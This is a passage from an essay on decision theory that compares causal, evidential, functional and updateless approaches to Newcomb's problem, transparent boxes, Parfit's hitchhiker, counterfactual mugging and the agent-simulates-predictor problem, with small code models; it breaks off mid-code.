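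This answer is less convincing when the predictor makes mistakes. A fifth of the great-grandfather's two-boxers do find the million, so the case the friend describes does occur. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing is still worth $800,000 on average and two-boxing $201,000, but the causalist rejects that way of calculating. Soares proposes separating the case in which the predictor reasons correctly from the case in which it errs, then combining the two. A causalist can reply that this begs the question. If the forecast is already fixed, the agent's choice helps determine whether it was correct, so the agent can't take the predictor's correctness as given while comparing its options.

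Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, raises a different difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, the agent considers what would be the case if its decision procedure had a given output. Suppose the opaque box is in fact empty. By the normal rules of English, Schwarz says, if the agent took only that box, it would get an empty box. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, people can also understand the conditional in a "backtracking" sense, in which the past would have been different too. He still advises FDT's defenders to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent one-boxed, and to speak only of supposing that FDT outputs one-boxing.

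Nesov's definition doesn't need the disputed English sentence, because Slepnev's proof-searching agent acts on implications rather than on what would ordinarily sound true. But Schwarz also worries about the supposition itself. If FDT in fact outputs two-boxing, then "FDT outputs one-boxing" is a mathematical falsehood, and anything follows from it, including that the box contains a million and that it contains a round square. He also doubts that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under such a supposition, since the agent remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false.

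The proof-searching agent has an answer to the first part of this, because it can't refute the supposition before it acts, and a rule such as the chicken rule keeps it from finding absurd consequences. An agent that reasons with probabilities has no comparable protection. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under an impossible supposition, and Schwarz notes that they list this as the main open question for their theory.

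He also gives a case in which acting on such a dependence makes life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", the man would quite possibly not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent in his place. The example makes one wonder why he should accept misery to secure an existence he already knows he has, though it doesn't refute the claim that his existence depends on what FDT outputs.

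Schwarz has his own explanation of why cooperating with a twin seems right. In his version, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a prisoner minds her twin's sentence as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence never does worse, so even a CDT agent has reason to choose it. This may well account for much of the cooperation we see among people, but it doesn't apply to Carlsmith's twins, who by stipulation want money only for themselves. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to one-box. Schwarz accepts that his caring CDT agent would take both boxes, and he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours.

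### What a fixed program can choose

In a forum exchange with Nesov, a critic raised the determinist's objection that I have no reason to one-box, whether or not my action is predetermined. If an algorithm predetermines it, what I feel I am choosing doesn't matter, and if nothing predetermines it, I should improve my position by taking both boxes.

Nesov replied that 71 + 12 determines 83. A calculator prints 83 because that is the sum, even if there are many calculators or someone has worked out beforehand what they will print. In the same way, a person's deliberation determines her choice even though physics carries it out and a predictor foresaw it. An algorithm whose result is predetermined still has to compute it, since the result isn't available to the algorithm until then. If someone told the algorithm that its result was 5, it could return 6, which would make the forecast wrong. A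 predictor can therefore know the result, but it can't correctly announce it to an agent that will contradict whatever forecast it hears.

The critic answered that it would be meaningless to discuss whether a calculator should print 83 or 84, because decision theory is about agents who could take any of several options, and there is nothing to advise when only one is possible. The critic also suspected Nesov of tacitly assuming a precommitment, since someone who faces the boxes now can't go back and become a one-boxing algorithm. Nesov said that nobody has to pick an algorithm, because the person already is one and that algorithm determines the choice.

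The point about calculators is good, but it counts more against the example than against the claim. A calculator never considers 84 or what would follow from printing it. A chess program does compare moves, and, as a commenter under Carlsmith's post observes, nobody thinks its analysis is wasted just because the code already fixes the move. People ask what such a program should play, meaning which move is best. The program plays a move because of the consequences it calculates. By contrast, nothing that depends on the answer to 71 + 12 helps to make it 83, so by Nesov's own 2011 sentence, the sum determines what every calculator shows but controls none of them. The analogy therefore shows only that a predictor's presence doesn't change what determines the choice. Control also requires an algorithm that compares its options.

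A subtler version of the objection is about which outcomes were available. Suppose both twins have defected, and someone tells one of them, "If you had cooperated, your copy would have cooperated too, and you would have a million dollars." Another commenter under the post points out that one can equally prove that the copy would have defected. The program defects on these inputs, so "you cooperated" contradicts the facts, and a contradiction implies both that the copy would have cooperated and that it would have defected. The commenter concludes that mutual cooperation was never more available than the outcomes in which only one twin cooperates.

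That is right for an observer who already knows what the program does, but the agent's position is different. It can rule out the mixed outcomes as soon as it knows that it and its copy are identical, but it can't rule out either of the other two without finishing its deliberation. Until then, it has only conditional predictions about its copy, as Nesov's 2012 criterion requires. This won't satisfy anyone who wants control to be a fact about the world, independent of what the agent can derive.

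### Correlation and shared algorithms

Another reader complained that Carlsmith writes "control" where he means "correlated". If correlation were enough for control, people would control many things that they plainly don't.

In the imaginary world from earlier, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose half the population has the lesion and gets cancer, and the other half has neither. If 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 20% of people without it do, then 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. The great-grandfather's boxes show the same pattern, since the opaque one is full for 80% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers. So we can't tell from the percentages alone that the second case involves control and the first doesn't.

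One can separate them by holding the agent's program and inputs fixed, supposing a different output, and working out what else would have to differ. The lesion acts by giving the agent a craving, which is an input to its deliberation. Given the craving, supposing that the program outputs "don't smoke" implies nothing about the lesion. Cancer therefore doesn't depend on the action in the sense that Nesov's principle requires, and the agent has no control over it. But if the great-grandfather made his forecast by thinking through the agent's reasoning, supposing that the program outputs "one box" does imply something about the forecast. If he merely looked for a gene that is common among one-boxers, his boxes are like the lesion, and the agent should take both. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) gives a simpler example of evidence without control. Learning that you own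 a Rolex is a sign that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer.

The choices of Carlsmith's twins also have a common cause, which is the copied program that deliberates in both rooms. So a common cause alone can't rule out control. The program makes the same comparison of payoffs in each room, and if the comparison came out differently in one, it would come out differently in the other. The lesion causes cancer without any such comparison.

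Soares draws a different conclusion from the twins' shared program. He thinks Carlsmith's sense of magic comes from using "you" for a single body. On his view, if two exact copies exist, there is no further fact about which of them is you, and when you act, both bodies move without either influencing the other.

People don't have exact copies outside thought experiments, but they may share a way of solving simple decision problems. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron who can tell whether someone will one-box but not what she would draw on a whiteboard. Omicron's forecast depends only on how she solves such decision problems. Soares therefore says that his decision algorithm controls the past, though he himself doesn't. He means that the algorithm controls what comes after each place where it occurs, and one of those places may be earlier than he is.

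He illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. If he and Carlsmith played it across a room, both would do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. The calculation would determine both their choices, and neither man would control the other. If they also had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, their pictures wouldn't match, because each drawing would depend too much on the man's personality.

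Carlsmith asked Soares if he didn't control the output of his own algorithm. Soares replied that the algorithm controls *his* output, though he agreed that a person controls a predictor who looks at her and copies her answer. Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent and suspected that the rest of the disagreement was about words.

A comment by Nesov under Carlsmith's post gives a substantive reason to say that the algorithm, rather than an individual copy, has control. In the example, copies of an agent in distant rooms numbered 1 to 5 write an integer on a blackboard. A room has an occupant only if its number differs from that integer by at most 1. If the copies write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If they would write 7, every room is empty. It is odd to say that the copy in room 3 controls whether room 3 has an occupant, since an empty room has no copy in it to control anything.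 The algorithm, however, has a definite output whether or not the room is occupied.

Thinking in terms of a shared algorithm also helps with imperfect copies. If one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, they may write different things on their whiteboards, but they will very probably press the same button. Carlsmith is less sure about a twin who sees a light that means "your copy has already chosen", because some people would defect in response to it and the copy didn't see the light.

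As an extreme case, he considers someone who reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were kind. Her kindness may correlate faintly with theirs, and he wonders whether this gives her a weak reason to be kinder. Even if it does, she doesn't control the guards in Nesov's sense, because that would require working out how their conduct depends on her choice, and she has no way to do so.

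### The agent that may be the simulation

Some philosophers, Neal among them, argue for one-boxing on causal grounds, because the agent may be the predictor's simulation rather than the original. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out what a CDT agent should do if it gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

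The method also works for some unreliable predictors. One that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, then fill the box at random if it lands heads and simulate the agent if it lands tails. Some philosophers say the agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and others say 1/3, but either is more than enough for the method to work.

Cooper and colleagues also consider the twins Dorothea and Theodora. In one version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Dorothea can picture Theodora as running three simulations of her, then with probability 5/6 doing what most of them do and otherwise doing the opposite. Cooper and colleagues prove that a sequence of such models can approximate any continuous dependence, even one that no single model fits exactly. Given suitable beliefs about which copy it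 might be, a CDT agent can then endorse the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance, though CDT may endorse other policies as well. The method fails for some dependences that jump abruptly. In certain problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of these beliefs always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

So if the predictor really does run a simulation, a causalist can often one-box without believing in non-causal control. In this approach, as Cooper and colleagues explain, the agent takes itself to influence either the physical choice or the prediction, depending on whether it is outside or inside the simulation. But those who say that the agent chooses the output of an algorithm, as Drescher and Yudkowsky do in different ways, hold that it influences both at once.

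The calculation also assumes that a simulated agent wants the original to get the money, but neither of Carlsmith's twins wants the other to get money. Even if an agent doesn't know which twin it is, cooperating costs it $1,000 and causes the other twin to get $1,000,000, so the uncertainty gives it no causal reason to cooperate. Carlsmith, too, doubts that uncertainty about who one is can rescue CDT.

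Some predictors don't simulate the agent. A predictor might find a short proof about the agent's program without running it, and then there seems to be no simulation that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could still identify with the prediction because, in their view, anything certain to act exactly as the agent does should count as a copy of it. That rule may be sensible, but under it the agent's reason for one-boxing is that the prediction must match its action, which is the logical dependence that the causal approach was supposed to replace.

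### Betting on deterministic laws

Deterministic laws of nature resemble a predictor, because together with the state of the distant past they entail everything the agent will do. Adam Elga, building on work by Arif Ahmed, uses this to pose a dilemma for CDT, and Fusco sets out the dilemma and tries to answer it. The agent is confident that a certain set of deterministic laws, *D*, is true. In the first problem, it can bet on *D* by raising its hand or against *D* by keeping its hand down, and raising it seems right. In the second, the agent gets a large prize if *H* is true, where *H* is the claim that the past was of a kind that leads, under *D*, to the agent raising its hand. It also gets a small sum for keeping its hand down, whether or not *H* is true. This is Newcomb's problem again, so a causalist keeps her hand down.

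Elga proves that the agent can't justify both choices if it gives no probability to combinations that contradict the laws. Supposing the agent raises its hand, *H* is at least as probable as *D*, because *D* can't be true without *H*. Supposing it doesn't, *H* is at most as probable as the falsity of *D*, because *H* and *D* can't both be true. If betting on *D* makes sense, *D* is more probable on the first supposition than its falsity is on the second. So *H* is more probable if the agent raises its hand than if it doesn't, and for a large enough prize the agent should raise its hand in the second problem too.

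Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent starts from the same probabilities in both problems. A causalist can reject this assumption, because in a well-studied version of CDT an agent's probabilities shift during deliberation as it becomes inclined towards one action. If Fusco is right, CDT is consistent. That would leave open whether the agent controls the past, but would remove one reason to think causalists are committed to acting as if it did.

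### Dennett's definition of control

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if and only if A "can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants (quoted in Gentry 2020, *Extended Control Systems*). To the extent that A can't put B into a state A wants, A doesn't control B. A doesn't have to be human, since Gentry applies the definition to a camera, where the autofocus controls the lenses and the photographer controls the autofocus.

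An agent that faces a perfect predictor easily meets part of this standard. It can one-box if it wants the opaque box to be full, and take both boxes if it wants the opaque box to be empty. The obstacle is the verb "drive", which normally refers to a cause. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control, citing remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't steer it after letting go. The stone is an example of causation without control, however, and a one-boxer needs control without causation.

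Dennett's definition excludes the box and the twin if "drive" is causal, but includes them if "drive" only means that B ends up in whichever state A chooses. The definition requires less than Nesov's 2011 sentence in one respect, because it describes what A can do and not why A acts.

Dennett's definition also suggests a meaning for Nesov's phrase "to the extent": control is incomplete when A wants some states that it can't bring about. Each of Carlsmith's twins can get the other to cooperate or to defect, but it can't bring about the outcome it would like best, in which it defects and the other cooperates.

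## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees before choosing whether the predictor has left it $1,000,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is that it is then rational to take both boxes. CDT recommends this in the ordinary problem too. EDT recommends taking one box in the ordinary problem but both boxes here, because once the agent has seen the million, leaving the $1,000 behind gives it no new evidence about what is in the other box.

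Agents that reason this way hardly ever see the million, because the predictor can follow the same reasoning. Agents that would leave the $1,000 behind nearly always see the million. This looks like control over the contents of the box, even though the agent can already see the contents when it acts, and taking the extra $1,000 won't make the million vanish.

### The four policies

Gary Drescher, who introduced the problem in 2006, gave the predictor a precise rule: put the million in the second box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing that box full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same conditional wording. The forecast concerns one particular situation, and the predictor has to make it even if that situation never arises. As a program, with `agent` now taking what it sees as an input, the problem looks like this:

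```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if agent("full") == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if box2 == 1000000 else "empty"
    box1 = 1000 if agent(seen) == 2 else 0
    return box1 + box2
```

The forecast is the call `agent("full")`, whether the box ends up full or empty.

The agent sees that the second box is either full or empty, and in each case it can take one box or both, so it has four possible policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* labels them one-boxer, two-boxer, conformist and rebel. The conformist takes one box if the second is full and both if it is empty, and the rebel does the reverse. The last column below gives the average payoff if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

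| Policy | On a full box | On an empty box | Payoff, perfect predictor | Average, 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Rebel | takes both | takes one | $0 | $10,010 |

The agent's response to a full box determines whether the million is there, while its response to an empty box affects only whether it gets the $1,000. With a perfect predictor, the one-boxer and the conformist get the same amount because neither sees an empty box. If the predictor sometimes errs, the conformist does slightly better because it collects the $1,000 when an error leaves the box empty.

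### Forecasting the actual choice

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the rule differently. His predictor fills the box if she has predicted that the participant one-boxes, and the rule doesn't specify what the participant sees. Read literally, it requires her to forecast the choice the participant will actually make after seeing what she has put in the box, which can itself affect the choice.

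| Policy | She forecasts one-boxing and fills the box | She forecasts two-boxing and leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | forecast comes true | forecast fails |
| Two-boxer | forecast fails | forecast comes true |
| Conformist | forecast comes true | forecast comes true |
| Rebel | forecast fails | forecast fails |

A conformist does whatever the predictor forecasts, so either forecast would come true. Even a perfect predictor is therefore free to choose between them, and her choice determines whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. A rebel diagonalizes against the predictor by reading the forecast from the contents of the box and doing the opposite. More computing power wouldn't help the predictor, because neither forecast would be correct.

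A predictor could get around this with an additional rule. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a predictor who simulates the agent seeing a full box and seeing an empty one, and falls back on a default if the two responses differ. Another predictor simulates one of these cases first and stops if the simulated agent behaves as predicted. A conformist then gets the million if this predictor happens to start with the full box, and $1,000 if the predictor starts with the empty one.

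Control through dependence needs Drescher's version, or some other rule that fixes the contents for every policy. To choose a policy for its consequences, an agent must be able to work them out, and in the version without a fallback it can do that only for always one-boxing and always two-boxing. Writing that version as a program has the same problem, because `box2` would depend on `agent(seen)` and `seen` would depend on `box2`.

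### Controlling what one sees

By Nesov's 2012 criterion, an agent looking at a full box has no control over the box's contents, because it can predict that the box is full without assuming anything about its own action. But the agent does control whether it actually sees a full box, because its response to a full box determines the forecast. If `agent("full")` returns 2, a perfect predictor leaves the box empty, and `agent` receives the input "full" only in the predictor's calculation.

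An agent that treats the observation as an established fact loses this control. Suppose a proof-searching agent receives the input "full" and adds "the second box is full" to its axioms. It can now prove from the predictor's rule that it one-boxes. If it follows the chicken rule, it then takes both boxes. The predictor computes `agent("full")` in advance, gets 2, and leaves the box empty, so the added axiom is false. The soundness of the original proof system doesn't prevent this, because the agent added the false axiom itself.

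The agent avoids this if it treats "full" as an input it must respond to and leaves open whether the box really is full. It can then prove from the code that `agent("full") == 1` implies a payoff of $1,000,000, and that `agent("full") == 2` implies at most $1,000. Control requires these conditional predictions, and an agent can derive them only if it hasn't already taken the contents as given. Yudkowsky and Soares build this into FDT. After an observation, a CDT agent revises its beliefs about the world and then compares actions. An FDT agent instead uses the observation to specify the input, and considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned each possible action for that input.

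*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the failure of CDT and EDT here as an inability to commit to a choice that is suboptimal in itself but belongs to an optimal policy. Both theories count an act's consequences only in the situation where the agent performs it. But the forecast depends on what the agent's policy prescribes for that situation, and this has consequences even if the situation never arises.

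In Drescher's version, the agent need only consider its entry for a full box, but in other versions it sometimes has to compare whole policies. Suppose the predictor who simulates both situations leaves the box empty by default, and so fills it only for an agent that would one-box in both. If a two-boxer changes only its response to a full box, it becomes a conformist and still gets $1,000. If it changes only its response to an empty box, it becomes a rebel and gets nothing. Changing both responses would get it the million, but it can't discover this by considering each change separately.

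Seeing what is in the box can also leave an agent worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold, which would turn the problem back into the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent one-boxes and the predictor can reliably predict that it will. An updateless agent doesn't need the blindfold, because seeing the million doesn't change what it does.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

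The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride into the city, on condition that she pays $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce this but, in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is in the city?

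CDT and EDT both say no, since she is already safe and paying only makes her poorer. An agent who knows that she will reason this way in the city can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves her in the desert. Treating the driver as a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one can compare the two policies:

- Pay in the city: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- Refuse in the city: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

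Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the two problems as equivalent and uses a single model of competing agents for both. However, an agent facing an empty box still has a decision to make, while a hitchhiker left in the desert does not. The hitchhiker therefore has only two policies, and neither the conformist nor the rebel has a counterpart. The driver's forecast is also conditional, because the driver has to predict what the agent would do in the city before anyone goes there.

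Whether the agent reaches the cash machine depends on what she would do there, and an agent who pays for that reason controls whether she is rescued. She can't send herself back to the desert by refusing to pay, though. If she refuses, the driver has made a rare mistake, and she keeps both her life and her $1,000.

Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both of the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this has to do with how the stories are told. In the box story we picture the money left behind, and in the driver story we picture death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved your life. Replacing the driver with a machine removes this moral element. The machine rescues the agent only if it predicts that the agent will later burn $1,000 in the street, and it destroys itself before then. Burning the money probably feels less compelling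 than repaying a rescuer, but the agent's payoffs are the same.

### Throwing away $1,000 for certain

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill states a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each option would yield should choose the option that yields the most. An agent that sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other seems to be in this position, so if it leaves the $1,000 behind, it gives up money for certain. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail. He thinks a victim who could escape ruin by paying $1 should pay, even if people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, because this victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that.

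*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* lists the consistent possibilities in Drescher's version with a perfect predictor: the agent sees a full box and one-boxes, or it sees an empty box and takes either one box or both. No agent can leave with $1,001,000, so an agent that one-boxes hasn't given up an outcome it could have had. This argument fails if the predictor makes mistakes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred finds the million and leaves with the full $1,001,000.

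The updateless reply doesn't require a perfect predictor. Imagine a hundred conformists and a hundred two-boxers who each face a 99% accurate predictor. About 99 of the conformists knowingly give up $1,000 and leave with $1,000,000 each. About 99 of the two-boxers find only the $1,000. The conformists do lose $1,000 by following their policy, but on average the policy earns $979,010 more than two-boxing.

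Schwarz grants that such agents fare better in one sense, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. Among agents who face the same boxes, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if one also counts their tendency to face better boxes, and someone could reverse this tendency by offering worse options to anyone who follows FDT. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives an extreme case in which a powerful being destroys every agent it judges to use a certain decision theory, and such a case can be constructed against any theory.

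Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent does, however it reaches its decision. A CDT agent could also get the million if it predictably left the $1,000 behind. They regard this as fair, unlike punishing an agent for its decision procedure. The distinction seems right, and it explains why the being that destroys agents is not a counterexample to control through dependence. If the agent's fate doesn't depend on any of its possible responses, the agent has nothing to control. But a causalist can accept all this and still say that an agent looking at a full box should take the other box as well.

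Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to one-boxing if given advance notice, so they should be willing to act as if they had. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes one way to precommit, in which the agent deposits $1,001 that it gets back only if it one-boxes. Taking both boxes is then $1 worse than one-boxing, even when the agent can see the million.

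However, the step from "it would have been wise to commit" to "it is wise to act as if committed" isn't valid in general. Barnett gives a counterexample, which he credits in part to Hilary Greaves, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. Preregistering and then joining would have gained you $50. If you can't remember whether you preregistered, and the probability that you did is p, joining now is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so you shouldn't join if p is below one half. The discount depends on whether you filled in a form last year. Drescher's predictor, by contrast, responds to what the agent would do on seeing the million, even if the agent never made a commitment. The precommitment argument works for the boxes because of this dependence,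 so it can't replace an appeal to it.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to an agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. Even CDT can recommend one-boxing to such an agent, as it can in the ordinary problem. MacAskill objects to what FDT recommends when the agent is sure it isn't the simulation.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with a case called Bomb, which is much harsher than the loss of $1,000. An agent can take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb and that taking it means slowly burning to death. A predictor who almost never errs simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left because the simulated agent took Right. According to FDT, the agent should take Left.

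Taking Left makes sense as a policy, provided that the simulated agent was also looking at a bomb. If the predictor errs with probability e, an agent who would take Left even when she sees a bomb faces one with probability e, and otherwise saves $100. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy is worth the risk when e is below about 1 in 100,000. But the agent in the story can see the bomb, so she knows that the unlikely outcome has already happened.

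The hitchhiker who pays in the city is alive because of her policy, and the agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box has the million because of its policy. The agent that burns in the bomb case has gained nothing from its policy, which is good because of what would have happened in cases the agent knows it isn't in. This difference may explain why someone could accept the updateless reply for the boxes but reject it for the bomb, though the difference doesn't matter to an updateless agent.

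*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to make such recommendations more palatable by treating them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. The agent should still do the same thing, but the behaviour becomes more familiar, since people do keep commitments even when doing so now harms them. But the agent facing the bomb never made a commitment, so it would have to die for one that it would merely have been wise to make.

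### Which state of knowledge to judge from

The updateless reply is to evaluate policies as if the agent knew the predictor's rule but hadn't yet looked in the boxes. That seems a natural choice in this problem, but in others it is much less clear what information the agent should ignore.

In 2009, Nesov devised a test case called counterfactual mugging. In Barnett's version, a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $1,000,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid him $5 on tails. It lands tails, so he explains all this and asks you for the $5. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50, while refusing is worth nothing. Given what you now know, paying loses $5. You never receive the million, so your position resembles that of the agent facing the bomb, though you stand to lose far less.

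Barnett thinks you should pay. On his theory, the agent reasons causally about the consequences of having a certain policy, and treats whatever has happened since the policy originated as still undecided, even if it has seen the result. He places the origin at the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, which for an artificial agent is its original source code. This cut-off is definite but odd. If the psychologist tossed the coin the day before someone wrote the agent's code, the agent no longer has to treat the result as undecided and apparently shouldn't pay, even though the psychologist's forecast depends on its response in just the same way.

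Barnett also considers a psychologist who keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and only then explains the game. He answers that this is a different decision problem, in which his theory doesn't recommend paying. That is true, but the agent then has to know which problem it is in, and it hears the explanation only after the toss. Suppose that, before meeting anyone, the agent expects an honest psychologist with probability q and a cheat otherwise. Paying is then the better policy if q is above roughly 1 in 100,000. An agent that believes the explanation will set q to 1 and pay. An agent that reasons from before it heard the explanation needs some other source for q, and it should also consider a psychologist who gives the million only to people who would refuse.

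Meacham, whose theory Barnett discusses, evaluates policies by the beliefs an agent ought to have before it has any evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one reasonable set of such beliefs. Barnett, drawing on work by Greene, objects that even if there is only one, an agent that used it would discard facts that matter to its decision. He thinks predictors give us a reason to look at a choice from an earlier time, but not to forget what we have learned about the world.

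In some problems there is no earlier time to go back to. A variant of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, and the psychologist asks for the money if the digit is odd. Since the digit was always odd, the agent can value the policy of paying only by giving some probability to a false statement of arithmetic, as if it hadn't done the calculation. An agent that works out the digit as soon as it hears the question may never have been in that state of ignorance, while a slower one was in it a moment ago. The two agents could disagree about whether to pay even if they had observed exactly the same things.

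## Two ways to be the stronger party, and the agent that simulates its predictor

An agent can sometimes find out what is in a closed box without looking. If the predictor is a program, and the agent has its source code and enough time, the agent can run the program and see what it did. The agent then has an epistemic advantage, meaning that it can find out more about the other party than the other party can about it. Stronger axioms can also give an agent this advantage, but they work quite differently.

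More computing power lets a program search more proofs and follow longer computations to the end with the axioms it has. Stronger axioms let it prove things that weaker axioms can't, however long the search. For instance, ZFC proves that PA is sound, which PA can't prove. Someone who reasons in ZFC can therefore know that a PA reasoner's conclusion will be right before knowing what it is. Similarly, someone who trusts a calculator knows that it will display the correct product of two twenty-digit numbers without having multiplied them.

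In two closely matched versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent with stronger axioms than its predictor gets $1,000,000, but an agent with more computing power than its predictor gets $1,000, although one might expect either advantage to help.

### A predictor weak enough to simulate

In April 2010, Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. He distilled it from prisoner's dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev published the problem in 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*, under the name "agent simulates predictor", or ASP. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

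Once the agent's simulation ends with a forecast, the agent gives that forecast a probability of 1, whatever it supposes about its own action. The opaque box is therefore full on either supposition if the forecast is one-boxing, and empty on either if the forecast is two-boxing. In both cases, two-boxing adds $1,000.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. It knows that the agent uses UDT and will simulate the predictor, so it concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation accurately shows this forecast, and the agent takes both boxes and collects $1,000. Drescher comments that the agent would be better off with a decision theory that led it to take only the opaque box here, provided the predictor could deduce that it would.

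The predictor in *Example decision theory problem* forecasts correctly, because the agent does take both boxes. A commenter still thought the problem contradicted itself, since the predictor foresees what the agent will do, yet the agent reasons as if the forecast would stay the same whatever it did. The agent supposes that it could one-box when the box is empty, which never happens, and the dispute is about whether it should have reasoned from that supposition. Another commenter thought that AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, would fail in the same way, because it could easily work out whether the box was full and would then take both.

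Slepnev turned the story into a problem about proofs. The agent searches all proofs up to some large length and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor searches only much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom, which says that the agent's proof system is consistent. With it, the predictor can reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000.
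2. It will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. If the agent one-boxes anyway, it must have found another proof, according to which one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000.
4. But then the agent's system proves two different payoffs for the action the agent actually takes, which makes the system inconsistent.
5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent two-boxes.

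The predictor reaches this conclusion without knowing X, and then leaves the box empty, which makes X equal to 0.

### A lemma about trusting a weaker system

Patrick LaVictoire later compared this failure with a case in which the agent succeeds. Both of his models depend on a lemma about programs that return either 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program halts, then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

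- The program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.

A "short" proof here has length about log N for a program that halts within N steps, which is roughly the number of digits in N. A program could run for 10^100 steps and the proof could still fit on about a page.

If PA proves that the program returns 1, then the program does return 1, because PA is sound, and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program returns 1, then it halts, so its whole computation can be written out step by step as a proof in PA that it returns 1.

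That second PA proof may be extremely long. LaVictoire took its length to be roughly proportional to N, but a commenter pointed out that it would normally grow faster, since a record of each step has to include the contents of the program's memory, which may have grown to about N symbols. The length doesn't affect the lemma, because the ZFC proof doesn't include the PA proof. It only uses a general argument that every halting computation has such a PA proof, and that argument doesn't get longer when the program runs for longer.

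### The agent with stronger axioms

Both models use the same world, in which `predictor()` returns 1 if it forecasts one-boxing and 2 otherwise:

```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    box1 = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box1 + box2
```

The agent goes through the four payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action for which it finds a proof:

```
def agent():
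    for payoff in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
        for action in [1, 2]:
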